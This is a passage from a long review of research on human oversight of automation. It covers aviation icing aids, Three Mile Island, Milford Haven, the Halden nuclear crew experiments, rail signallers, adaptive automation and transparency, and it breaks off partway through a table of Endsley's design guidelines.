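Ice can stall an aircraft's wing or its tail, and the two stalls need opposite responses. The pilot should lower the nose and add power if the wing stalls, but the usual advice for a tail stall is to raise the nose and retract the flaps. A pilot who misjudges where the ice is can therefore choose the wrong response and crash from a recoverable stall.

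Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two kinds of display meant to help pilots deal with ice on the aircraft. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display showing where the ice was, another had a command display recommending what to do, and the third had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four without ice. The displays were right 70% of the time.

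Accurate information from either display helped pilots, but inaccurate information left them worse off than having no aid. In a paper on the wider icing project, Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) report that pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. They don't say whether the last two figures come from one display or both.

One can use these shares to estimate how reliable an aid must be to reduce stalls. At 70% reliability, pilots would stall in 0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%, or about 39% of cases, which is worse than with no aid. The aid would have to be about 83% reliable to match the stall rate without it. Even if pilots trusted a better aid so completely that every wrong recommendation caused a stall, the required reliability would rise only to about 85%. This supports the view that the benefits of high reliability can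 outweigh the harm from over-reliance, at least if only stalls matter and all stalls are equally bad.

Wrong information did harm on both displays, but it did more on the command display than on the status display, especially in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder therefore preferred status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This agrees with the hypothesis that risk rises when automation goes from analysing a situation to choosing an action. Bragg and colleagues add that a command display may be better if the pilot has to respond at once, even at the risk of some wrong actions.

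### What the industry changed

Some remedies were changes to the equipment. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the display so that a descent rate appears with four digits and no longer looks like an angle. European regulators ordered airlines to replace most of the Pitot probes of the type that had iced up on Air France 447. Such changes are probably the most dependable remedies because they remove a cause of confusion or failure without requiring pilots to be more attentive.

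Regulators also changed the requirements for new designs. At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot of a China Airlines Airbus tried to overpower the autopilot, and the aircraft crashed. Learmount reports that this accident finally prompted the FAA to review human factors in the cockpit, and that the review found pilots' understanding of automation was often poor. According to Flight Safety Foundation (2008), the American airlines' association also called for action on common mode errors, and US regulators revised their standards for flight guidance systems in 2006. The rules now require the current mode and any automatic change to be shown on a display, not just by the position of a switch.

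The BEA made 41 recommendations after Air France 447. Flying's *The Final Chapter* singles out better training, clearer instrument indications and a review of how stall warnings behave at very low speeds. A 2013 US rule required airlines to use simulators to train pilots to recover from full stalls, and to train them to monitor more effectively. Airlines also renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", to make clear that monitoring is that pilot's job. Many airlines encourage crews to fly by hand when conditions allow, and some now let pilots choose suitable automation features instead of using fixed levels of automation.

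It is much harder to say whether the training works. Fatal accidents are now so rare that a single crash changes the yearly figures. Airbus counts three in 2025, or 0.09 per million flights, but leaves out the Air India crash that killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet settled its cause. Including it would raise the rate to 0.11. There are too few accidents to measure the effect of one training course, particularly when airlines change several things at once.

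The experiment by Casner and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the usual form of manual practice. Eleven of their 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, which exercises their hands but leaves the computer to work out where the aircraft should go. None of them practised navigating by radio beacon. If diagnosis and navigation are the skills that fade, pilots need to practise them, and could do much of that on an ordinary computer. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand.

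The limits of attention that Bainbridge described restrict how much training can improve monitoring. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring but question whether much improvement is possible when the system seldom fails. Barshi, a NASA psychologist, notes that researchers have been describing surprises from cockpit automation since the 1980s.

Regulators have become more cautious about removing people from the cockpit. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a study of flights on which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. The study concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, partly because a pilot who has just woken up may be too groggy to take over and nobody would be checking the pilot who is awake. Air France 447 crashed even though two pilots were at the controls and the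 captain had been away for less than ten minutes when the trouble began.

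## What has process control learned?

Operators in the control room of a refinery or power station usually have longer to respond to trouble than the pilots of Air France 447, who had a little over four minutes between the first sign of it and the crash. They have longer because large volumes of liquid and steam heat up, fill and drain slowly. This slowness also delays the effects of an operator's actions. An operator who opens a valve may wait several minutes for the level in a tank to change, and may have adjusted something else by then.

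The parts of a plant are also coupled, so a change in one alters conditions in others. If a valve between two vessels sticks shut, one vessel overfills and the other runs low, and both set off alarms. The operator has to work back from the alarms to the valve.

A plant's automation consists of many small devices. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list five kinds in one simulated nuclear plant:

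- Interlocks block actions that would be unsafe in the current situation.
- Controllers regulate things such as power, temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep values within their operating range.
- Protections keep safety-critical values within their limits.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

A confused pilot can disconnect the autopilot and know roughly what has stopped, but a plant operator has no equivalent switch. If the operator takes over one controller, the others keep working and react to whatever the operator does.

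Several people usually share the control room, so one may know something the others need. Nuclear crews also rely heavily on written procedures. Nobody can watch every reading in a large plant, so operators depend on alarms to know when to act. Working alarms have caused control rooms at least as much trouble as the unnoticed alarm failures Bainbridge worried about.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure, as designed. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed. They did not act on other readings that suggested otherwise, and did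 not realize that the reactor was losing cooling water.

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the total, escaped through the valve and the system that normally draws water off the reactor. Part of the core melted. The operators could have kept the accident minor by closing a backup valve to stop the leak, or by leaving the high-pressure pumps on, which would have kept the core covered even with the backup valve open.

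A command and its result nearly always agree, so operators learn to treat a light that shows the command as evidence of the result. Watching this light more closely would not have revealed the result, although the operators could have checked the light against other instruments. A ship's bridge avoids this problem by displaying the rudder's actual angle as well as the angle the helm has ordered.

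A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Operators cannot learn what has just changed from an alarm that is always on. Operators also testified that one of the maintenance tags hanging on the panels covered the indicator light of an emergency water valve. Crews did not systematically check the state of the plant and its valves when shifts changed. Watchkeeping rules require a ship's officer to make this kind of check when taking over a watch.

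The commission also criticized the operators' decisions and said that inadequate training had left them unprepared. So although the accident is strong evidence against that indicator light, it does not show how much of the crew's confusion came from the light and how much from poor knowledge of the reactor.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and all but one of its units shut down during the morning. *Explosion et incendies*, a summary by the Belgian government's Direction risques chimiques, reports that a low liquid level in the remaining unit caused several valves to close. One of them failed to reopen when the level recovered, although the control room display showed it as open. Several columns and tanks then overfilled.

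The operators eventually tried to send the excess to a flare, which burns off unwanted gas. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that the flare system overloaded and a corroded pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour. According to the EU's Joint Research Centre, a heater ignited the drifting cloud, which exploded 30 seconds after the pipe broke. The explosion happened on a Sunday, when few people were at work. It injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

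Fifteen years after Three Mile Island, another crew believed a false valve indication. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators also received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if every alarm was correct, nobody could read, interpret and act on each one that quickly.

The UK regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, adds in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the displays gave no overview of the process. An operator who could see the flow into and out of a vessel on one screen might have noticed that more was going in than coming out. The regulator also blames poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The company had several chances to prevent the accident because it began slowly and a refinery unit, unlike an aircraft in flight,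 can usually stop.

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published guidance on how many alarms one operator can handle.

| Situation | Alarms for one operator | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running | Fewer than one in ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Steady running | One in five minutes | Manageable |
| Steady running | One in two minutes | Probably too demanding |
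| Steady running | More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Excessive |

At Milford Haven, two operators received alarms at a rate of about 250 in ten minutes, or 125 each if they divided the alarms evenly. Even the best rate in the table allows 72 alarms in a twelve-hour shift. These limits are rules of thumb and apply only to the number of alarms. A plant could meet them by removing useful alarms, and the misleading light at Three Mile Island would not have violated them.

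A better way to reach the limits is to reserve alarms for conditions that need an operator to act. Engineers can also write software that hides alarms it classes as consequences of an earlier one. But such software automates analysis of the situation, and operators may come to depend on it. In the air traffic experiment described earlier, students who relied on highlighting often missed a dangerous pair of aircraft that the software had failed to highlight.

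### From students to plant operators

Neither accident tests the lumberjack model, because nobody can rerun either one with less automation. Experiments can vary the automation, but 14 of the 18 in the 2014 meta-analysis included students. Jamieson and Skraaning found that, of the other four, one gave military personnel a task outside their expertise and another gave military personnel a futuristic task that only partly matched theirs. The third tested air traffic controllers, and the fourth, Sarter and Schroeder's icing study, tested airline pilots. Only the experiment with controllers has a score for performance after the automation failed, and it showed no significant effect. The meta-analysis therefore contains almost no evidence about how professionals recover from automation failures.

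The Halden reactor project, an international research programme in Norway, has simulators in which operators can run an entire nuclear plant. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four of its studies and concluded that levels of automation were a poor guide to what happened in each of them.

In the 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified each of six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check these classifications against records of the plant's automatic devices. They counted how often the devices acted and how long they ran, subtracted the work that operators did by hand, and tried various combinations of these measures. Depending on the formula, almost any scenario could come out as highly automated or hardly automated, and no formula reproduced the experts' classification.

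This is a serious problem for assigning a single level to a whole plant, but less of one for the lumberjack model, which requires only a ranking of versions of the same system. The study still could not test the model properly, because the researchers deliberately let the scenarios differ along with the automation. If operators did worse in a highly automated scenario, the reason might have been that the scenario itself was harder.

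In a 2009 study, researchers looked for operators who were out of the loop. Automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power and did basic monitoring, while operators stepped in when a system failed. The operators had no experience of automation that actively controlled the whole plant. To detect drops in awareness and performance, the researchers used video, simulator logs, interviews and a process expert who pressed a button when a crew seemed to have lost track. They found 17 probable out-of-the-loop cases and 127 in which operators seemed to be in the loop. After experts had examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected deterioration was absent.

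If highly automated plants reliably caused operators to lose track of what the plant was doing, a search this thorough should have found clear cases. But the study varied the displays, the staffing and the complexity of the scenarios, and had no comparison group with less automation, so it cannot show whether the operators would have done better if they had done more of the work manually.

In 2002 the researchers studied a narrower kind of automation, software that guides operators through a written procedure and can carry out some of its steps. The first experiment, in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF, found that automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures.

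That null result is very weak evidence. The published statistics imply only six participants, if each worked in all three conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another. The participants could ignore the software, and they worked alone, whereas real operators work in crews.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Most of the dispute stems from the second 2002 experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning published as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019, in print 2020). Eight licensed crews of three ran a full nuclear plant simulator with four degrees of procedure automation, starting from manual.

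Each scenario started with a roughly half-hour test of the plant's pressure relief system. The crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves controlled by them had closed. One relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island, and the crew was supposed to shut off the flow with a separate block valve. A disturbance such as a leak or an electrical fault then brought the relief system into use. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused trouble again. The crews went through four versions of this scenario, each with a different valve and disturbance, and the researchers randomly assigned the versions to the degrees of automation.

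| Measure | With more automation | Does it fit the lumberjack model? |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant change | No |
| Task performance | No significant change | No |
| Workload | No significant change | No |
| Awareness | Better | No |
| Operators' rating of their cooperation with the automation | Worse | Not something the model predicts |
| Operators' rating of out-of-the-loop difficulty | More difficulty | Yes |

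Jamieson and Skraaning put the most weight on awareness, and say that automation accounted for 30% of the variation in it. That figure is for a straight-line trend across the four conditions, while their figures for the two ratings are for the overall difference between conditions, which accounts for 41% of the variation in cooperation and 20% in out-of-the-loop difficulty. The overall difference for awareness accounts for 11%. The effect on the crews' complaints about the automation was therefore statistically stronger than the improvement in their awareness.

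### Was it a fair test?

Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve, rather than the procedure software, had failed. They wanted a test in which the software disappeared, suggested a wrong step or failed to report a critical condition.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve also stopped the software, because the software could not go on to the next step until the valves were in the right positions. Endsley, who defends the lumberjack model, agreed with them on this point, saying that many real automation failures are like this. Still, software that stops is easier to deal with than software that recommends the wrong action. In the robotic-arm experiment, the autopilot caused damage by continuing towards the table. The Halden experiment is good evidence about failures where the software stops, but provides little evidence about failures where it continues with the wrong action.

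The distinction between routine and failure performance is evidently hard to apply. In their 2018 article, Jamieson and Skraaning listed this experiment's performance result under routine performance, but the published paper treats it as failure performance and states that there was no routine measure. Wickens and colleagues consider the missing measure a flaw because the model compares the two kinds of performance. The result can still test the prediction about recovery on its own, but it doesn't show whether the more automated versions helped much with normal work. If they made little difference there, one would expect little difference after a failure.

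The measure of awareness is the weakest part of the experiment. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant readings, and the researchers checked whether the ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators at Three Mile Island would probably have rated the relief valve as important, but they were wrong about its position.

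Endsley adds that by the end of a scenario, a crew may have worked out what it did not understand when the fault occurred. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the valve caused trouble throughout, so the operators had to keep it in mind. They also say that freezing the simulation for questions might have disturbed the crews, and they cite an earlier Halden method that tracked operators' eyes. In two studies, scores from that method correlated with answers to questions during a freeze at about 0.5 in absolute value, and the researchers designed the questionnaire as a cheaper way to get similar information. Those correlations support the eye tracking, but nobody has shown that the questionnaire would match the freeze questions equally well.

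Jamieson and Skraaning reasonably object to a double standard. Three of the four researchers who criticized the questionnaire had also worked on the 2014 meta-analysis, which accepted indirect signs of awareness.

Wickens and colleagues also think the paper should have given more weight to the operators' ratings of being out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the model predicts performance, and that people may rate automation badly because it is new or they dislike it. Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, takes the ratings more seriously because experts know a good deal about their own limits and may sense that one more problem would have overwhelmed them, even when they coped. This is plausible, but the experiment did not add another problem to test it.

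There were also only eight crews, so a simple comparison of two conditions would detect a moderate difference (half the standard deviation of the differences between each crew's two scores) less than a quarter of the time. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. They calculated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and they again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This answers much of the objection, although automation could still have caused a smaller delay than the analysis was designed to detect.

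Another problem is that every scenario included a stuck relief valve. Endsley argues that after the first one, the crews would have expected another. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the order was random and that the crews did not simply learn the answer. Some never found the block valve solution, and others found it at different points or applied it late. These results show that the task stayed difficult, but the crews could still have expected the fault. The lumberjack model predicts the most trouble when a failure is unexpected, and at most one of the four scenarios could have surprised the crews.

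### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument about the valve led to a broader one about what counts as automation failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by Skraaning and Jamieson, argues that researchers define the term either too narrowly or too broadly. If only a fault inside the automation counts, the definition leaves out many real accidents. If any unexpected behaviour counts, two researchers can study different things under the same name. The paper proposes three categories of automation failure, and a fourth for slips and misconceptions that start with people or organisations. The ship examples here are illustrations.

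| Category | What goes wrong | Example on a ship |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | Part of the automation stops working | The collision-avoidance computer loses power |
| Systemic failure | Parts work badly together, or the automation acts on bad data | The radar sends the computer a false echo |
| Interaction breakdown | The design hides something people need to know | The system changes mode without making this clear |
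| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People use the automation wrongly, often because of poor training or design | An officer switches it off by accident |

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show why a narrow definition of automation failure is inadequate. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) explains that a system called MCAS pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the wing was close to a stall. The software itself followed its rules correctly. Boeing's designers and test pilots had expected crews to recognize the problem and use an existing checklist. They had not allowed for the many other alarms and false readings that the same sensor fault would cause, which kept the pilots busy diagnosing several problems at once. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that operators regard any loss of support as a failure of the automation,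 whichever component caused it.

The journal that published the taxonomy invited responses and received fifteen. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) argues that human factors specialists should focus on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, whether or not it has failed. *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* (Cooke) proposes studying how a whole system of people and machines responds. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Chiou discusses how the concept of automation failure becomes less useful as the system's boundaries widen. She also worries that people could use the taxonomy's categories to blame operators.

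Endsley's criticism matters most for the dispute about professionals. She points out that nobody has shown that people respond differently to each category of failure. If crews recover equally well from a failed computer and a false radar echo, the taxonomy may help investigators without improving any prediction. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that this evidence is missing and are studying how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures.

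Two of the respondents, Kanaan and Donmez, used the categories to sort 93 studies of automated driving and found that only two involved a systemic failure. Loft adds that the automation in laboratory studies, including his own, usually fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect a failure. Operators in the field often can learn when to expect one. For example, an officer may know that the radar loses small boats in heavy rain, and watch more closely when it rains. Experienced operators may therefore handle familiar weaknesses better than the laboratory results suggest, but remain just as vulnerable to a failure that fits no pattern.

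### Railway signallers

Another test with professionals used automation that they already worked with every day. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six rail signallers, all with at least five years' experience at a large London signal box. In a training simulator, each signaller controlled the same trains at three levels of automation. At the low level, they set every route by hand. At the medium level, trains followed fixed paths unless the signaller intervened. At the high level, a program set the routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains.

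Each session lasted half an hour. After 15 minutes, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to send trains around it. They rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes, and the simulator scored how well the trains kept to the timetable.

| Automation | Workload before the closure | Workload after it | Score for the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
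| Medium | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| High | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Workload rose most steeply with high automation, as the signallers suddenly had to get involved, but it stayed lower than in the other two conditions. Performance scores for medium and high automation did not differ significantly, and two signallers did best with the medium level. Balfe and colleagues therefore suggest that a simpler system might provide much of the benefit at a lower cost.

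The signallers also changed how they watched. With high automation, they spent about six minutes of every fifteen sitting back and looking at the screens, compared with about 20 seconds when they set every route by hand. After the platform closed, they sat up and monitored more actively. They placed electronic reminders on signals to stop the program from sending trains the wrong way. These are a safety device, but signallers have learned to steer the automation with them. People who know a system's weaknesses can evidently relax and still step in when they have to.

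However, an announcement told the signallers when to step in, so they did not have to discover for themselves that the program's algorithms were unreliable after the closure. Balfe and colleagues did not measure awareness because they had no validated way to measure it in signallers. The simulator also gave only one score per session, so nobody can tell how well the signallers performed after the closure. The experiment supports the model's predictions about routine work and workload, but does not test its prediction about recovery.

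A more recent nuclear experiment also favours a lot of automation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared several degrees of automation for controlling a simulated steam generator. The best overall results came from high automation and from a design in which the operator consents to the computer's actions. However, these overall results could hide poor recovery if good routine performance outweighed it.

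### How much of the model survives?

Endsley argues that a few studies without the expected effect do not refute the lumberjack model, because it predicts only that problems become more likely with more automation. She also notes that some of the null results were in the predicted direction. In one, twenty air traffic controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than by hand, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model makes a universal prediction, and that its supporters should either show that it holds in realistic work or change the model.

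Both have a point. Some small experiments will miss a real effect. But if supporters can explain each missing effect afterwards by pointing to good displays, an easy task or too few distractions, a designer can predict very little with the model.

Endsley also classified 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, and found that 58% involved lost awareness or people who were out of the loop. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose track of automated systems, but not that the risk rises with the degree of automation, because they leave out flights on which crews with the same automation coped and flights on which crews with less automation lost track.

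Professionals therefore do experience the out-of-the-loop problem, but it remains unproven that the problem steadily worsens for them with each added degree of automation. The Halden result makes a large effect unlikely when trained crews follow a procedure and meet a fault they have seen before. It is much weaker evidence about a first, unexpected failure in which the automation itself gives wrong advice. A convincing test would give licensed crews many hours of reliable automation, ask them factual questions about the plant, and then immediately give them one wrong recommendation.

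Until someone runs that test, designers have good reason to try out failures in a realistic simulator with the people who will do the job, rather than rely on a scale of automation to predict the results. The same applies to ships, where an officer supervising an automatic ship may have as much training and time as a nuclear operator but often has no crew in the room and no written procedure for the situation.

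## Which designs help people take over?

Trained crews may cope better than students, but people sometimes fail to recover when automation goes wrong, and designers have tried several ways to help them. It matters who notices the problem first. In a handover, the automation detects a problem and passes control to the person, whereas in a takeover the person detects it and takes control. A good alarm can help with a handover. But near Cali, the flight management system was steering accurately to the beacon the crew had entered, so it had no fault to report and the crew had to notice the mistake themselves.

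### Keeping the person in the decision

If people understand less because they have stopped making decisions, one remedy is an intermediate level of automation that leaves some decisions to them. The best support comes from the simulated NASA arm, where a failure of the guidance line, which left people steering, did far less harm than a failure of the autopilot. But the autopilot performed best in routine trials, so choosing the guidance line means giving up some routine performance to limit the damage from a rare failure.

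Asking for a person's consent doesn't guarantee that they think about the decision. An officer who has approved two hundred sensible turns will probably approve the next one without checking it against the chart. A designer could make the officer choose a turn before seeing the computer's suggestion, which would force a comparison but take time and irritate officers on a quiet night. Timing also matters, because the students in Endsley and Kaber's study recovered slowly when they had made their decisions well in advance.

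### Handing tasks back and forth

A fixed level of automation will often not suit the situation, giving too much help on a quiet night and too little in a crowded strait. Adaptive automation changes during operation how much the machine does. The software estimates how busy the operator is, then takes over a task if the estimate rises above an upper limit or gives one back if it falls below a lower limit. When the operator makes the change instead, researchers call the automation adaptable.

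Software can respond to the operator's state, such as heart rate or pupil size, to an event, such as entering a harbour, or to the operator's mistakes. In Johnson's meta-analysis, triggers based on the operator's state gave the largest benefits, and triggers based on performance gave the smallest and least consistent. Some operators found it stressful to have a task taken away because they had made an error.

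Johnson found that adaptive automation improved awareness and handling of failures by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.55. With a benefit of that size, a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation would do better than one without it about 58% of the time. The reduction in workload was larger, at 0.50 standard deviations. But the comparison groups included people working manually as well as people with fixed automation, and any automation would be expected to reduce work compared with none. Only two of the 35 studies tested people's manual skill afterwards. One found no difference and the other found a slight decline.

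In an experiment published in 2004, Kaber and Endsley combined adaptive automation with different levels of automation. According to Johnson, performance on the main task depended mostly on the level of automation. Periods of automation helped people with a second task, which was to monitor something else, presumably because they had more attention to spare. This doesn't show that people would take over the main task any faster.

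*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (November 2025), reports an experiment on how such changes should happen. In it, 24 Army aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: keeping a moving circle on a target, responding to warning lights, following radio instructions and managing fuel. Physiological measurements are too noisy to estimate workload reliably from moment to moment, so the software calculated workload from whichever tasks were active.

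Each aviator did four ten-minute sessions. In the voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest handing over a task or taking one back, and the aviator decided. In the forced sessions, the software made the change and the aviator could not refuse. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the limits that triggered a change. The researchers froze the simulation to ask factual questions and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

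| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

In Vogl and colleagues' experiment, average scores for multitasking, monitoring and projection were better with the panel, and only comprehension was worse. The aviators' workload ratings did not differ significantly. Yet the paper concludes that the panel increased workload and worsened multitasking, monitoring and projection, and it recommends hiding the panel by default. The most likely explanation is that the researchers misread some results after reversing the performance scores so that a higher number would mean more workload.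 If the mistake is in the table instead, the conclusion could still be right, but until the laboratory resolves the discrepancy, this experiment is not a good reason to hide information from pilots.

The evidence for voluntary changes is stronger. Comprehension averaged about 0.84 with them and 0.64 without. But one comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated, and people naturally remember changes they made themselves. Perception was somewhat worse with voluntary changes.

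Aviators who had chosen the change also spent less time looking at the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as healthier trust, but it could equally be complacency, especially as the automation was designed to score only about 80% on that task. The experiment did not include a sudden failure that would have shown which interpretation was right.

### Showing what the automation is doing

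Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. It should help with takeovers because a person who can see the automation's reasoning can notice errors in it. On a ship's bridge, a transparent system would mark the vessels it had taken into account, so the officer could quickly see if it had missed a fishing boat.

Engineers in some other fields use "transparent" in the opposite sense. A transparent computer network is one that users never notice. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call this "seeing through" the automation, as opposed to "seeing into" it. They argue that Boeing deliberately designed MCAS, the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, to be transparent in the "seeing through" sense, so that pilots would not notice it. When it failed, pilots had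 no display showing that it was moving the aircraft's trim.

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report the most realistic tests, three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. In the first two, displays showed the activity of small devices spread through the plant, such as interlocks and controllers, and this improved the crews' performance. In the third, software carried out steps of the operating procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but these displays did not improve performance.

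At least two reasons for the difference are plausible. One is that operators wondering why a valve is shut can read in a note beside it that an interlock is holding it, while a separate display is one more thing to watch. Another is that the crews in the third experiment may have needed less explanation because they knew the procedures and could predict the next step. The results can't show which reason is right because the experiments differed in the type of automation as well as the displays.

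Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe also reviewed tests of the best-known framework for transparent displays, which US military researchers developed for automated agents. More information sometimes improved performance and trust, but gains in awareness were small or absent, and workload mostly stayed the same. The experimenters interpreted the framework differently and built quite different displays, so the mixed results are weak evidence about which information to show.

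Explanations on the screen are known to draw the officer's attention away from the traffic outside, and the officer has the least time to read them when they matter most. It therefore makes sense to put the most important information where officers already look and to show longer explanations only on request.

Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, say that an overseer needs the power to intervene as well as knowledge of the system. The Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crew had some of that knowledge but too little power to act on it. According to a preliminary investigation, they correctly switched off the electric trim that MCAS was using, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that it was very hard to trim by hand.

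### Obvious modes and early warnings

In *Human Factors & Aviation Safety*, her testimony to Congress about those crashes, Endsley (2019) gives three conditions under which automation is most likely to confuse pilots: it acts when no one has just given it a command, the pilots don't fully know how it works, and it gives them little feedback. Training can help pilots understand the automation, and designers can address the other two conditions by having the system announce a change before making it. A ship that has finished avoiding another vessel could display "returning to route, turning to port" and wait ten seconds before turning.

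Endsley experienced this kind of confusion herself while driving a Tesla Model S for six months to study its automatic features and her own situation awareness. In the study, published in 2017, she reported confusion about modes, unexpected interactions between them, difficulty learning how the system worked, and a tendency to get distracted. Her situation awareness also varied more. One driver can't show how common these problems are, and Endsley knew what she was looking for. But ordinary buyers will probably get confused too if a specialist in mode confusion did.

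A warning has to come early enough for people to prepare to take over. According to a review of automated driving cited by Saghafian and colleagues, drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels almost half a mile in that time. A ship at 15 knots covers only about a tenth of a nautical mile, but it takes much longer to turn.

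Designers have often assumed that people react much faster than they do. Endsley told Congress that the 737 MAX's design assumed pilots would respond to a failure within three seconds. People have to notice an alert, work out what it means and often check it against other information. Each step takes longer when several alerts arrive at once. Vibration may help people notice an alert. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on wearable displays suggesting that touch can direct a driver's attention better than sounds or lights.

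People who are warned to stay attentive can also learn when inattention will not trigger a warning. Fourteen drivers new to partial automation used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They learned to answer its reminders faster, so fewer reminders escalated, but they also learned when they could ignore the road without setting one off. A prompt response shows that the driver is awake and has a hand free, but the driver may still not know what is on the road ahead.

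All of these measures work best for handovers. A system can flash a light when it loses its satellite position, but it can't warn anyone about a boat it hasn't detected.

### Giving goals instead of commands

The amount of detail in the operator's commands is a separate choice from the level of automation. Endsley calls it the granularity of control, and her slides list four kinds. In the crossing encounter, they might look like this:

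| Kind of control | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| Manual | Turns the wheel and watches the heading |
| Programmable | Enters a new course, the point where the turn starts and the point where the ship returns to its route |
| Playbook | Selects "pass behind this ship", and the system works out the turn |
| Goal-based | Orders the ship to reach the harbour by six and stay two miles from other vessels |

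A play is a manoeuvre that designers prepare in advance, like a play in American football, where a short call tells every player what to do. It should help in an emergency because the officer can redirect the system with one command instead of steering by hand or typing in a route. The crew at Cali spent time and attention on reprogramming during the descent, so a simpler command might have helped. The system would still have needed to show them the resulting path, because a simpler command could also have let them select the wrong destination faster.

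The drawback is that people who give the system only goals are less involved in how it reaches them. In Endsley's oversight model, this is one of the factors that reduce engagement. Her Tesla study is consistent with this. The automation replaced continuous steering with a series of separate commands, and she reported that the driver's decisions became more complex. A driver now has to decide whether the car can handle the next stretch of road, as well as how to drive it.

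Plays also cannot cover every situation. If no prepared manoeuvre fits, the officer has to switch to finer control, possibly after months without using it. Endsley says that teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft will need goal-level control and a system robust enough to handle a wide range of conditions. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but not an experimental result on how well people recover when a play goes wrong.

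### Endsley's guidelines

Endsley turned four decades of research into design guidelines in *From Here to Autonomy*. A press release about the article, *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), lists seven main principles. The ship examples below are illustrations, and the last column shows the main kind of support for each principle.

| Principle | Example on a ship | Main support |
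|---|---|---|
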